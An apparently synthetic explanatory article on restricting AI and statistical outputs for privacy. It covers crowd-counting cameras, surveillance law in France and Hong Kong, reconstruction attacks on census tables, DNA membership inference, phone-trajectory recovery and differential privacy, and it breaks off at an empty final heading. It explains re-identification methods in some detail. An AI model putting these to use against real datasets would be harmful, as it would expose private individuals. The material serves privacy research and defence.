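# Restricting which kinds of prediction an AI model may output as a safety control

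## What an output restriction is and whom it must stop

An output restriction is a technical or legal rule that lets a system give some categories of output but not others. Statistical offices used such restrictions long before machine learning, publishing census totals but withholding the individual forms. Developers and public bodies now apply the idea to AI systems. For example, a chatbot may be allowed to describe a stranger in a photograph but not name them, and a street camera may be allowed to count a crowd but not recognise anyone in it.

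The Hague uses cameras to count people in crowds. According to *Pressure measurement*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register (the title is a machine translation of the Dutch for crowd measurement), each camera records for a few seconds, and a server next to it counts the people in the picture and deletes the footage. A traffic controller uses the count to decide when the crowd is too large and roads need to be closed or traffic diverted. The algorithm's training included people on bicycles, in wheelchairs and crawling, but the entry describes it as "not meant to recognise people". "Recognise" here means identifying individuals, so the software can detect that a shape is a person in order to count it but is not allowed to determine who that person is.

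The number that reaches the traffic controller is an aggregate output, meaning a figure or summary about a group, such as a count, an average or a description of a cluster. An individual-level output is a record, score or statement about one person, but it does not necessarily identify that person. An identifying output establishes who someone is or is enough to single them out, while a descriptive output reports what someone looks like or is doing without identifying them. French law, for instance, let cameras at large events flag eight kinds of event. *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?*, a guide from CNIL, the French data protection authority, lists a person lying on the ground after a fall as one of them. Such an alert concerns one person but does not name them. A detailed enough description can still identify someone, for example when only one wheelchair user passes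 a certain corner every morning.

Cities choose this control over having no cameras because it keeps the useful function. Amsterdam ran a counting system at three busy sites, including Dam Square, from 2019 to 2021. According to the Algorithm Register's *Public Eye* entry, the city wanted crowd numbers good enough to decide when to put up route signs or make a street one-way. Those decisions don't require identifying anyone. Staff needed about 70 per cent accuracy and got about 90. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), which sets out a general framework for allowing one use of information while preventing others, calls the underlying difficulty the bundling problem. A doorman needs only the birth date on a driving licence, but a birth date cut out of the licence proves nothing, so the customer hands over the name and address too. Camera footage bundles the size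 of a crowd with everyone's face in the same way, and a system that processes the footage and outputs only the count separates them.

The rule is also easy to state. Amsterdam's current one, in the Algorithm Register's *Shape recognition public space*, lets cameras detect vehicles and flows of people but bars facial recognition and any other technique that leads to direct identification. A councillor can understand that without knowing how the software works. Outsiders can check at least part of it. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reported that Amsterdam published Public Eye's code and enlisted universities and privacy experts to evaluate it. The published code shows what the software does only if the city runs that version, which readers can't confirm from the code.

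### Where a restriction can sit

Designers can place the limit at several points between the data and the person who reads the answer.

- The interface can offer a fixed menu of answers. Public Eye's dashboard gave staff the number of people present and no images. Someone has to decide in advance which questions the system will answer, and the operator who builds the menu can also lengthen it.
- A filter can act on finished outputs. Another of the Algorithm Register's *Pressure measurement* entries covers an ended pilot on the Scheveningen promenade in The Hague, where software blurred the camera clip after counting people and analysing how groups behaved. A filter has to catch every forbidden output, and whoever runs it has the unfiltered version in hand, if only briefly.
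- A developer can train the model to refuse, as with chatbots that decline to name people in photographs. This takes training examples of what to decline. Control lies with the developer, and with anyone else who holds the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and can retrain it.
- The maker can leave the capability out, or remove it. Amsterdam tested a radar sensor that registers people only as a collection of dots, and openresearch.amsterdam's *Relaunch mmWave sensor* stresses that this limit lies in the hardware and "cannot be undone by a software update". The maker has to give something up for good: the project aimed at areas of 15 by 15 metres at most, and resolution fell as the range grew. An operator who wants faces must install different equipment.
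- The data holder can add random noise to totals, so that one person's presence barely changes the published figure. Differential privacy is the mathematical form of this. The data holder decides how much accuracy to give up.
- A contract or a law can forbid the output. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, reused the wording of the 2023 law for the Paris Olympics: the systems may signal only the preset events that their makers programmed them to detect, and may produce no other result. Such a rule needs someone to notice breaches and punish them, and it belongs to whoever can amend the text.

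Real systems combine these layers. The Hague uses an interface that outputs one number, deletes data beside the camera, and has a legal basis in the Dutch Municipal Act. Such a system may be weaker than it looks, because one party can sometimes undo several layers at once.

### Three parties to stop

An outsider sees only the outputs. For Public Eye, an outsider was anyone who opened the city's website, which showed the crowd count for one site, the Marineterrein. The restriction is strong against outsiders because a crowd count contains no faces and the page never held an image they could extract. They can still collect many permitted outputs, compare them with each other and combine them with facts from elsewhere.

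The operator is in a very different position because it runs the system and has the inputs. Public Eye ran on existing city cameras, according to Cities Today (2021), so the footage used for counting could also be fed to other software. The city also kept about 300 images per location for training, and a small number of employees had permission to look at them. The Algorithm Register rates the privacy risk as fairly low because the cameras hang too high for anyone to recognise people easily, but it also lists some of the Marineterrein cameras at a height of only three metres.

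The amount of work an operator must do to get the withheld output varies, and there is little public evidence about it. In a French parliamentary debate, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 02 février 2026* (2026), one speaker said everyone knows that ticking one box turns on facial recognition in this type of software, but cited no product. The use of BriefCam, a video-analysis program, is better documented. In November 2023 the French news outlet Disclose reported that Interior Ministry services and some towns were using BriefCam software that included facial recognition. The next month the data protection authority, CNIL, decided to inspect. CNIL (2024) found that the police and gendarmerie were not using such analysis on live video. It accepted analysis of recorded footage for judicial investigations, provided the services followed criminal procedure and declared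 the use to CNIL. The finding on live video is reassuring, but journalists prompted the inspection, and nobody could have made the finding by looking only at the ministry's outputs.

Appointing an overseer helps guard against operators but creates what *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* calls the recursive oversight problem. An overseer who inspects the information directly becomes another, better-informed party able to misuse it.

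An output restriction may also have to stop an authority that can change the rule, such as a legislature, a ministry, a police command or a company's board. Menus, filters and noise limit what passes from the operator to outsiders, but leave the operator's own access unchanged. An authority doesn't need to infer a face from a crowd count, because it can instruct the operator to start matching faces. If the operator complies, every layer the operator controls is defeated. A measure that fully stops outsiders can therefore do nothing against an authority. Leaving the capability out of the hardware adds cost and delay, because somebody has to buy and fit new devices, but a camera may already be in place. Amsterdam's radar trial, for example, had an ordinary surveillance camera mounted on the same wall for comparison.

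Hong Kong shows how short the delay can be when the capability is already in place. In July 2025 a police senior superintendent, Eric Leung, said that many of the force's new street cameras already had facial recognition functions, which could go live "when our backend is ready", according to RTHK's *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* (2025). On 3 October, a date given in NDTV's *Hong Kong To Have 60,000 Surveillance Cameras With AI Facial Recognition* (2025), the security secretary, Chris Tang, told legislators that the AI then in use handled crowds and number plates. He added that the system lacked facial recognition but that the technology would "inevitably be applied to people", according to The Standard's *Police consider facial recognition technology in expanding surveillance network*. The two statements are compatible if the cameras had the function and the system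 behind them did not. On 16 November 2026 the police deployed facial recognition across the whole network, by then more than 5,000 cameras, according to the agency report in Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026).

Hong Kong officials had announced the change in advance, so they were using a power they had openly kept. France is the harder test, because a statute set the limits. The 2023 law excluded facial recognition and all biometric identification, and it set the camera trial to end on 31 March 2025. CNIL explained that only a new law could extend the trial. Parliament then extended it to 2027 and later to 2030, according to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that campaigns against the technology. Earlier rules had confined the software to events. The latest law also allows it near buildings and public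 places at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, for three months at a time, with unlimited renewals while the threat lasts. None of the changes to camera analysis that the group lists adds facial recognition. On this evidence, the legislature has greatly loosened the limits on time and place but kept the limit on identification.

### Four ways to fail

A restriction fails by reconstruction when someone works out withheld individual records from outputs that the rule permitted. Suppose a counter at a clinic door publishes the number of people inside every minute, and a neighbour sees one woman enter during the minute when the count rises from 11 to 12. Twenty minutes later she comes out and the count drops back to 11. The neighbour can combine the published counts with that sighting to work out how long her appointment lasted.

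A permitted output can also be used for harm directly, without anyone reconstructing a restricted output from it. Public Eye estimated the density, direction and speed of crowds as well as their size. Those figures would be enough for a police force that wanted to break up a lawful march, even without the marchers' names.

Repurposing means using a system, dataset or model for a task other than the one it was built or approved for. The output rule may formally remain in force while the data goes to a system that the rule does not cover. RTHK reported that Hong Kong's police were negotiating in 2025 for access to video feeds from the city's transport, housing and leisure departments and its railway company, and planned to study adding cameras in malls and office towers. Police would then search for suspects using footage from cameras that the housing department had installed for its own purposes.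 Writers on surveillance call the gradual accumulation of such changes function creep.

Finally, an authority can lift the rule. Nothing leaks and no one breaks a law, so an audit the day before would have found no problem.

### What "reliably" means

Anyone who calls a restriction reliable is making a claim about how often it fails against a stated adversary. They have to specify who the adversary is, what the adversary already has (the outputs alone, other data about the same people, the raw footage, the model's weights), how many attempts it gets, and what counts as success. A percentage means little without these details. The Algorithm Register reports 90 per cent accuracy for Public Eye, but that figure measures how well the software counted people in its training images, not how often anyone could have identified them.

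Even a filter that rarely fails is likely to let a forbidden output through if an adversary can try enough times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a filter misses one forbidden output in a thousand, an adversary who can try a thousand times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

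Failure rates also need a baseline. If 80 per cent of a town's residents vote for the same party, an attacker can guess that party for everyone and be right 80 per cent of the time without seeing the model's outputs. An attacker who uses the outputs and is right 82 per cent of the time has therefore learned very little from them, while one who is right 99 per cent of the time has learned a great deal.

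An authority that can lift a restriction needs only one decision to do so, so time is a better measure of how well the restriction holds against it than repeated attempts are. The useful figures are the share of comparable restrictions still in force after five or ten years and, for those that ended, how much notice the people in the data had. In Hong Kong, a little over thirteen months separated the security secretary's October 2025 statement from the deployment of facial recognition across the network.

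## Rebuilding individual records from published totals

An outsider who sees only permitted totals can sometimes work out an individual's data from them. The simplest method is differencing, which means subtracting one total from another so that only one person's data remains. Suppose a firm publishes its monthly payroll. In May it paid twelve employees €41,300, and in June, after Anna left, it paid the other eleven €37,900. If nobody else's pay changed, Anna earned €3,400 a month.

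Setting a minimum group size doesn't help here, because a firm that withheld totals for fewer than ten employees would still publish both figures. A database that answers questions on request has the same weakness. Someone can ask how many employees are on sick leave, and then how many employees other than the finance director are. A rule that checks each answer separately can't catch this, because only the two answers together reveal whether the director is on leave. The system would have to compare each request with every earlier one, including requests from other people who might pool their results.

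### From a few totals to one answer

Reconstruction extends this to many totals at once. Suppose three people live on a block, and the statistical office publishes their median age, 30, and their mean age, 44. The middle person is 30, and the three ages add up to 132, so the other two add up to 102. The younger of those two can be any age from 0 to 30, which leaves 31 possible pairs in whole years, from 0 and 102 to 30 and 72.

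Each further table rules out some of the possible pairs of ages. If a table of age bands shows one resident between 75 and 79, only five pairs remain, from 23 and 79 to 27 and 75. If another table shows two women with a mean age of 54, they must be 30 and 78, the only remaining ages that add up to 108. Since 78 is paired with 24, the third resident is a man of 24. Only one set of three records fits all the tables, even though no table listed an individual.

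For a real census, the attacker uses a computer to do this. The unknowns are how many people of each kind live in a block, such as Hispanic women aged 25 to 29, and every published figure gives an equation linking some of them. The unknowns must also be whole numbers and can't be negative, which rules out many more solutions.

### Why approximate answers can be enough

Publishing slightly wrong figures prevents this only if the errors are large enough, as the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003. In their model, a database holds one secret bit for each of *n* people, say 1 for a patient with a certain diagnosis and 0 for a patient without it. The attacker can name any group of patients and receive a count of its 1s that is off by at most *E*. If *E* is much smaller than the square root of *n*, an attacker who asks about enough random groups can recover nearly every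 bit with a feasible amount of computing. For 10,000 patients, the square root is 100, or 1 per cent of the database. The theorem gives only the order of magnitude of this threshold.

The attacker searches for any candidate database whose counts come within *E* of all the answers. At least one exists, because the real database passes this test. Suppose a candidate marks more than 2*E* ill patients as healthy, and consider the question of how many of exactly those patients are ill. The true count is more than 2*E* and the candidate's count is zero, so no answer can be within *E* of both, and the candidate fails. A candidate that passes on every possible question therefore marks at most 2*E* ill patients as healthy. By the same reasoning, it marks at most 2*E* healthy patients as ill, so it makes at most 4*E* mistakes in all. If every answer is accurate to within 25, any candidate that passes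 is right about at least 9,900 of the 10,000 patients.

Nobody could ask about every possible group, but Dinur and Nissim showed that about *n*(log *n*)² random groups are enough, which is under two million questions for 10,000 patients. A bad candidate's mistakes partly cancel out in a random group, so if it is wrong about *m* people, its count is typically off by about the square root of *m*. When *m* is a sizeable share of *n*, that gap is of the order of the square root of *n*. Answers with much smaller errors will often reveal the gap, so each question eliminates some bad candidates until none are left, but larger errors would hide the gap. The threshold is awkward for data holders because a survey of *n* people already has sampling error of about this size, and users usually want the added error to be smaller.

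The attacker in the theorem chooses groups freely and knows who is in each one, but readers of published tables usually do neither. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, describes later work that extended the attack to ordinary cross-tabulations. That work assumed the attacker already has everyone's full record except for one sensitive attribute, which the review calls an important limitation. The theorem also requires numerical answers, so it doesn't directly cover an AI system's prose summaries. The review identifies only one successful attack of this type on real, predefined statistics, and the US Census Bureau carried it out on its own tables.

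### The simulated attack on the 2010 US Census

The 2010 census covered 308,745,538 people, and the Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about them. Many of these described single census blocks, the smallest areas the Bureau uses. About 6.2 million blocks had residents, and some had only one resident. Before making the tables, the Bureau swapped the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere. It considered the swapped file too sensitive to publish, so it released individual records only for a 10 per cent sample and identified locations only by areas of at least 100,000 people. It made the block tables from the same file and relied on aggregation to protect people's privacy.

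Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested whether an attacker could reconstruct the swapped file from the published tables. The Bureau funded and supervised the research, and it had cited earlier results from the same project as a reason for adding random noise to its 2020 tables. The team used 34 tables, none of them about households. The block tables gave sex by age band, race in 63 categories, Hispanic origin by race, and separate counts for adults and young people. The tract tables, which covered the larger areas that contain the blocks, gave sex by single year of age for various racial and ethnic groups.

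A reader can reconstruct the simplest cases by hand. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table lists him as white, another as male and aged 25 to 29, and a third as not Hispanic. For larger blocks, the team wrote each published figure as a sum over possible records and used Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to find whole numbers that satisfied all the equations.

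More than one reconstruction may fit the tables. Abowd and colleagues therefore ran a second calculation to find how far two reconstructions of the same block could differ if both fitted every table. For 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, the reconstructions couldn't differ at all. In those blocks the reconstruction must be an exact copy of the swapped file, with age in 38 bands. Across the whole country, at most 20.1 per cent of records could differ from the swapped file in any detail. The calculation uses only public data, so an attacker could run it too and would know which records were certain. An earlier version without two of the race tables had solved only 65 per cent of blocks exactly, with 83 million people, so those two tables exposed another 14 million.

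The rebuilt records reproduce the swapped records, not the forms people filled in. 91.9 per cent of them matched the original responses when age was grouped into bands, but 46.6 per cent matched when exact age was used. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, the match rate with age bands fell to 74.0 per cent. The swapped records matched the original responses at the same rate in those blocks, so the swapping caused the errors and the reconstruction added almost none.

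### Adding names to the rebuilt records

To link the rebuilt records to named people, the team used an outside list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. For each person on the list, they looked for a rebuilt record with the same block, sex and age, and copied its race and ethnicity to that person's entry. The paper calls this re-identification, which means attaching a name to a record released without one. It is also attribute inference, which means working out an undisclosed fact about a known person, because the attacker starts with a name and learns that person's race.

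The team tried two lists. One combined files that the Bureau had bought from four commercial vendors between 2009 and 2011. Only 37 per cent of its usable records agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age band. The other list came from the census responses, with race and ethnicity removed, to simulate an attacker with excellent data. The team counted a match as confirmed if the original responses showed the same person in that block with the same sex, age, race and ethnicity.

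The share of confirmed matches also needs a baseline, because in a mostly white area anyone can guess most residents' race, whether or not those residents returned a census form. Abowd and colleagues count an inference as a breach only if it depends on the person's own form. If a block has nine white residents and one Asian resident, the tables would show no Asian residents without that person's form, so an attacker who correctly identifies the person as Asian must have learned it from the form.

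The authors therefore singled out an exposed minority of people in exactly solved blocks. Each was the block's only resident of their sex and age band, and their race or ethnicity differed from the most common one in the block. The last column of the table shows how often an attacker would be right by simply guessing the most common group.

| People covered | Outside list | Matched | Confirmed | Share of matches confirmed | Share confirmed by guessing |
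|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a usable record | Commercial | 166.1 million | 68.5 million | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| Everyone with a usable record | From the census | 267.8 million | 208.5 million | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| Exposed minority | Commercial | 587,000 | 560,000 | 95.4% | 3.3% |
| Exposed minority | From the census | 2.42 million | 2.30 million | 95.2% | 2.5% |

Across the whole population, the attack was about as accurate as guessing. Guessing almost always failed for the exposed minority of 3.4 million people, but the attack was right for 2.3 million of them, or 68 per cent. Swapping had altered or moved the records of most of the rest, which protected them. The 95 per cent accuracy reported in the paper's abstract counts only the people in this group whom the attack could match.

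These figures are much smaller than the Bureau's 2021 court estimate of at least 52 million exposed Americans and potentially 179 million. The latest version still reports large national totals, but its authors call them "difficult to interpret" as a measure of breached confidentiality. The 2.3 million figure is better evidence of harm from the tables, although reaching it requires an outside list as accurate as the census. With the commercial list, the attack got 560,000 right.

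### What the critics dispute

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, challenged the Bureau's earlier finding that 46.48 per cent of its rebuilt records matched someone in the block on exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. They simulated 10,000 blocks and found that random combinations of age and sex matched someone in the block 52.6 per cent of the time. When they also assigned everyone the most common race and ethnicity in the block, they estimated a match rate of 40.9 per cent. They pointed out that the Bureau's match rate was higher in larger blocks, as expected from chance, since a large block probably contains someone of almost any age. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, made a similar argument using real 2010 census data.

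The first two rows of the table confirm that Ruggles and Van Riper were right about the national figures. But the Bureau's reconstruction did better than random guessing in blocks with fewer than ten residents. It got all four characteristics right just over 20 per cent of the time, while guessing got age and sex right 2.6 per cent of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper reply that anyone can rearrange the main age table into individual records with near-perfect accuracy, and that guessing an exact age within a five-year band works about one time in five. This explains the 20 per cent without any complex algorithm, but it also implies that the tables disclose nearly everything except exact age.

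The two sides also interpret the effect of swapping differently. In an early Bureau experiment, swapping half of all households lowered the match rate only from 44.6 to 42.7 per cent, which Ruggles and Van Riper took as a sign that most matches were due to chance. In the latest version, Abowd and colleagues found that raising the swap rate from 5 to 50 per cent cut exact-age agreement from 46.8 to 32.7 per cent, which is hard to explain if most matches were due to chance.

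In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objected that many reconstructions fit the same tables. One tract in Laramie County, Wyoming, had 13 Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29, spread over nine blocks. The tract table gives their exact ages (one aged 25, seven aged 26, two aged 27, two aged 28 and one aged 29) but not who lives in which block. The ages can be assigned to the men in 308,880 ways that all fit the tables. Muralidhar made ten reconstructions of all 338 men in that age band and matched each one to a hypothetical list of named people. On average, two reconstructions gave the same name to the same record only 16 per cent of the time.

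This is a strong objection to any claim that depends on exact ages. But the 97 million exact records use age bands, and Abowd and colleagues proved that no second solution exists for those records. Muralidhar's example also involves people who are hard to tell apart. In one of the blocks, ten men are in the 25 to 29 age band. Four are white and non-Hispanic, four are Black and non-Hispanic, and two belong to other groups. An attacker can get the correct list of ten from the tables but can't tell which man is which. None of the ten belongs to the exposed minority, because none is the only man of his age band in the block.

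By 2024 the critics were arguing that reconstruction was too easy to be newsworthy. In *Escalation of Commitment*, Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024) used a few tables and simple arithmetic to rebuild sex, age group, race and ethnicity for over 90 per cent of the population. For one Manhattan block, the tables show 50 women aged 22 to 24, two of whom are Hispanic. Of the 44 white women, 43 are non-Hispanic, so one is Hispanic. The block has no Hispanic Asians, so the other Hispanic woman must be the one listed under "other" race. Muralidhar and Ruggles conclude that the Census Bureau must have known this was possible when it published the tables, and that listing people this way harms nobody unless someone can attach names to the records.

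They argue that the Bureau's method of attaching names to records was circular. Suppose ten women in a block are all aged 22 to 24, white and non-Hispanic. The attacker randomly assigns ten names from the outside list to the ten rebuilt records, then checks whether the census lists each named woman in that block with those characteristics. All ten matches are confirmed, as they would be in any other order. By their count, sex and age group single out only 17.4 per cent of people within a block, so most of the Bureau's matches were arbitrary.

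This objection holds for the national totals but not for the exposed minority. Each of those people is the only one in the block with their sex and age band, so there is no other name to swap with theirs. Their race or ethnicity, which is the fact being tested, comes from the tables and not from the outside list.

In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which rebuilt records an attacker could trust even when several solutions fit. They started from a random dataset and adjusted it until its totals came close to the published ones. They repeated this many times and ranked each record by how often it reappeared. The top-ranked records were very likely to exist in the data under attack, which was synthetic data that the Bureau had released to resemble the census. The experiment ran on an ordinary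 desktop computer.

Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2024), in *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*, repeated the experiment and counted how many people shared each top-ranked record. In every setting they tested, the top-ranked record was the most common one in the data, shared by dozens or hundreds of people. Rare records, which belong to the people most at risk, didn't rank at the top. The method also generated at least four times as many distinct nonexistent records as there were distinct real ones.

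Dick and colleagues replied that having the same record as other people doesn't protect someone's confidential information. If two 46-year-old married men of the same race and education have identical records, an attacker who recovers that record learns both men's incomes without knowing which record belongs to which man. This reasoning is valid, but Sánchez and colleagues answer that the attacker must also rule out other men with the same public details and a different income, which the method's many false records make difficult. On this evidence, the ranking is a poor way to find vulnerable people. The exact solutions of Abowd and colleagues don't depend on the ranking.

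Researchers still disagree about how much harm this does. Ruggles and Van Riper say that the census asks for little sensitive information and that much of it is available from voter registration or property records. But what people consider sensitive can depend on who is looking. Dick and colleagues note that census data helped the US government find Japanese Americans for internment during the Second World War. Abowd and colleagues argue that race was only an illustration, and that the same method could show whether someone is in a same-sex marriage or has an adopted child. They haven't demonstrated this, and Muralidhar and Ruggles doubt that it would work. They point out that the Bureau didn't cross-tabulate family relationships by age, sex and race at block level, which means that many different sets of records would probably fit the published totals.

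*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of privacy in the US census, reports no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's answers. An attacker who only downloads public tables leaves little trace, so the lack of known cases is stronger evidence against public scandals than against undetected use.

### Finding one person in pooled DNA

Some aggregates are dangerous even if nobody can rebuild a record from them. Medical geneticists compare people who have a disease with people who don't, and they used to publish how common each genetic variant was in the two groups. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed how to test whether a particular person was in such a group, which reveals that the person has the disease if they were in the disease group.

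The test needs the person's own genetic profile and the variant frequencies in a similar reference population. At each position *j* in the genome, the person's value *Y* is 0, ½ or 1, depending on whether they carry no copies, one copy or two copies of the variant. Homer and colleagues calculated

*D*(*j*) = |*Y*(*j*) − *P*(*j*)| − |*Y*(*j*) − *M*(*j*)|,

where *P* is the variant's frequency in the reference population and *M* its frequency in the published group. *D* is positive when the person is closer to the group than to the reference population. They then averaged *D* over all *s* positions, divided by its standard deviation and multiplied by the square root of *s*. For someone in neither sample the result should be near zero, and a large positive value points to membership of the group.

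The test works because it combines many positions. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 0.30 in the population, and a person with two copies joins a group of 500. On average this raises the group's frequency by 0.0014, while chance moves it by about 0.015, so one position is almost no evidence that the person is in the group. Averaging over 10,000 independent positions makes the chance variation a hundred times smaller but leaves the person's average effect unchanged. Homer and colleagues detected people whose DNA made up less than 0.1 per cent of a mixture.

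The US National Institutes of Health took its pooled frequencies off the open web in 2008 and made researchers apply for access. In November 2018 it reopened most of them but kept controls on studies it considered sensitive. The attack still worked, but it requires the target's DNA profile, and the agency decided that for most studies the scientific benefit outweighed the remaining risk.

*Reconstructing Genotypes in Private Genomic Databases from Genetic Risk Scores* recommends never releasing the frequencies, because an attacker who combines them with genetic risk scores can reconstruct individual genomes precisely in various settings. It also advises researchers to use the same participants in every analysis. Otherwise, an attacker can compare two analyses and isolate the few people who appear in only one, much as comparing the two payroll totals isolated Anna.

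### Following people through mobile-phone counts

Phone companies can release the number of users near each mast at each moment, with no names and no links between one moment and the next. In 2017 Fengli Xu and colleagues rebuilt individual movements from such counts. The method needs no prior information about any user. It relies on people moving predictably and having different routines.

At night most people stay where they are, so the method places each person near the same mast in the next time slot. During the day it uses each person's current position and speed to predict where they will go next, then finds the assignment of people to masts that best fits these predictions while matching the published counts. This produces a separate path for each person for each day. The method then links paths from different days that seem to show the same routine, such as those with the same home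 and workplace.

Xu and colleagues tested this on data from a mobile app and a phone network, each covering tens of thousands of users or more, and recovered paths with 73 to 91 per cent accuracy. Part of that accuracy is easy to achieve because most people spend the night in one place. The recovered paths have no names attached, but someone who knows where a person lives and works can often identify that person's path.

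The test counts were exact and covered the same users throughout. A few isolated crowd counters, like those in Amsterdam, provide much less information for rebuilding individual records, because people keep entering and leaving the area they cover. Counts that a phone company publishes for a whole city every half hour are much closer to the conditions in which the method worked.

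## Adding noise to totals, and what the guarantee covers

Differential privacy, the mathematical form of adding noise to totals, limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. A random procedure *M* satisfies it if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

*D* and *D*′ are any two databases that are identical except that one contains one extra person's record. *S* is any set of possible outputs, such as all published counts above 45. Pr is the probability over the random noise, and *e* is about 2.718. The data holder chooses *ε* (epsilon), and a smaller value makes the two databases harder to tell apart.

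Suppose a neighbour knows every record in a clinic's database except Tom's, and thinks there is an even chance that Tom is in it. After seeing an output with an epsilon of 0.1, the neighbour can be at most 52.5 per cent sure that Tom is in the database. That limit rises to 73 per cent at an epsilon of 1 and to over 99.99 per cent at 10, so a system can satisfy the definition and still give people almost no protection.

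### Noise for one count and for a hundred

The simplest way to protect a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Each step of 1 away from zero makes the noise less likely by a factor of *e*^*ε*. Suppose the clinic has 40 diabetic patients including Tom, and 39 without him. To publish 42, it needs noise of 2 if Tom is in the data and 3 if he isn't. Noise of 2 is *e*^*ε* times as likely as noise of 3, which is the largest ratio the definition allows.

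The standard deviation of this noise is √2/*ε*. At an epsilon of 1 that is about 1.4, and the clinic will publish a figure between 37 and 43 about 95 per cent of the time. At 0.1 it is about 14, and the range widens to between 10 and 70. The noise doesn't depend on the size of the count, so an error of 14 would badly distort a count of 40 but hardly matter in a count of 40,000.

Each further output weakens the protection. If the clinic answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise at an epsilon of 1, anyone could average the answers to reduce the noise to about 0.14 and find the true count. The definition accounts for this because the epsilons of separate outputs add up, a property called composition. Those 100 answers have a total epsilon of 100, which is no useful guarantee in practice. To keep the total at 1, the clinic has to give each answer an epsilon of 0.01, which adds noise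 of about 141 to a count of 40.

If the 100 counts cover 100 different villages, each person affects only one count, so every count can still use the full epsilon of 1. If the same people appear in all 100, the clinic can reduce the noise by drawing it from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and accepting a tiny probability of exceeding the limit. The noise then grows with the square root of the number of counts, so 100 counts need about ten times as much noise as one.

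The limit holds regardless of what else the attacker knows, how much computing power they have, or what they do to the published figures. But it covers one person at a time. For a household of five, the limit on what the output reveals about them together is five times epsilon.

### Conclusions about people who never took part

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter standard: a database should reveal nothing about a person that readers couldn't have learned without it. Dwork proved in 2006 that no useful database can meet this standard. In her example, an attacker knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Publishing that average reveals Gross's height to the attacker, even though she isn't in the data.

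Adding noise doesn't help here. In a survey of 10,000 women whose heights lie within a range of one metre, one woman's height can change the average by at most 0.1 millimetres. At an epsilon of 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.14 millimetres.

Dwork's general proof uses the published answer as an encryption key, which works because a useful release must tell readers something they couldn't have predicted. Someone who knows the answer in advance can use it to encrypt a secret about Gross and give the attacker the encrypted text. The attacker can't decrypt the text until the data holder publishes the answer. This construction is contrived, but the height example needs only an ordinary remark about someone.

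Differential privacy compares what an attacker learns when a person is in the data with what the attacker learns when that person is left out. It limits the harm that comes from taking part, but not the harm that comes from what the data shows about people in general. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can raise every smoker's premiums, including those of smokers who refused to join the study.

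### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau announced in 2018 that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census. According to *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, the Bureau did so because faster computers and wider access to voter lists and commercial data had made it easier to re-identify people. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, led the change. He was later the lead author of the study that simulated an attack on the 2010 tables.

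The system added noise to counts at every level from the nation down to the block, but kept the total population of each state exact. It then adjusted the noisy figures until they were whole numbers, none was negative, and the smaller areas added up to the larger ones. This adjustment biased the counts. If a block had no Native American residents, the noise was as likely to be negative as positive, but the system raised negative results to zero and left many positive ones in place. On average, the published counts were therefore too high for small groups and too low for larger ones.

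For the tables that states use to draw voting districts, the Bureau set a total epsilon of 19.61, of which 17.14 covered the data about people. At 17.14, the inequality allows one person's record to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 28 million. This is the worst case for all the tables combined, and an attacker trying to learn one person's race would face far more uncertainty than it suggests. But with a bound this loose, the evidence that the system protects people comes mainly from tests. Abowd and colleagues report that the system defends against reconstruction attacks, and that the available alternatives would either fail to protect people or damage the data too much for redistricting. Several of these researchers had worked on the system, so they were partly judging their own design.

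Demographers objected to the loss of accuracy well before the release. In 2020 Alexis Santos-Lozada and colleagues found that an early version changed population counts for minorities in small and rural areas so much that it would distort estimates of their death rates. Christopher Kenny and colleagues tested a later version in 2021 and found errors that depended on an area's racial and partisan mix. The Bureau then raised the epsilon for data about people from 10.3 to 17.14, which made the figures more accurate but weakened the guarantee. The smallest places still had errors, such as an official population of two for Monowi, a Nebraska village with one resident.

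The final system was more accurate than its critics had feared. In 2024 Kenny and colleagues estimated that it was about as accurate as swapping, the method used in 2010, and that the errors from both were generally no larger than other errors in the census. The errors from either method could still be substantial in places with few people.

Kenny's team had also used voters' names and addresses to predict their race, and did so as accurately with the noisy tables as with the 2010 tables. They took this as a failure of privacy. Mark Bun and colleagues replied that such a prediction relies on patterns in names and neighbourhoods, which would be the same if the voter had never returned a form. Bun's group was right about what the definition covers, but it doesn't protect a voter who wants to keep their race private from this kind of prediction.

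### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

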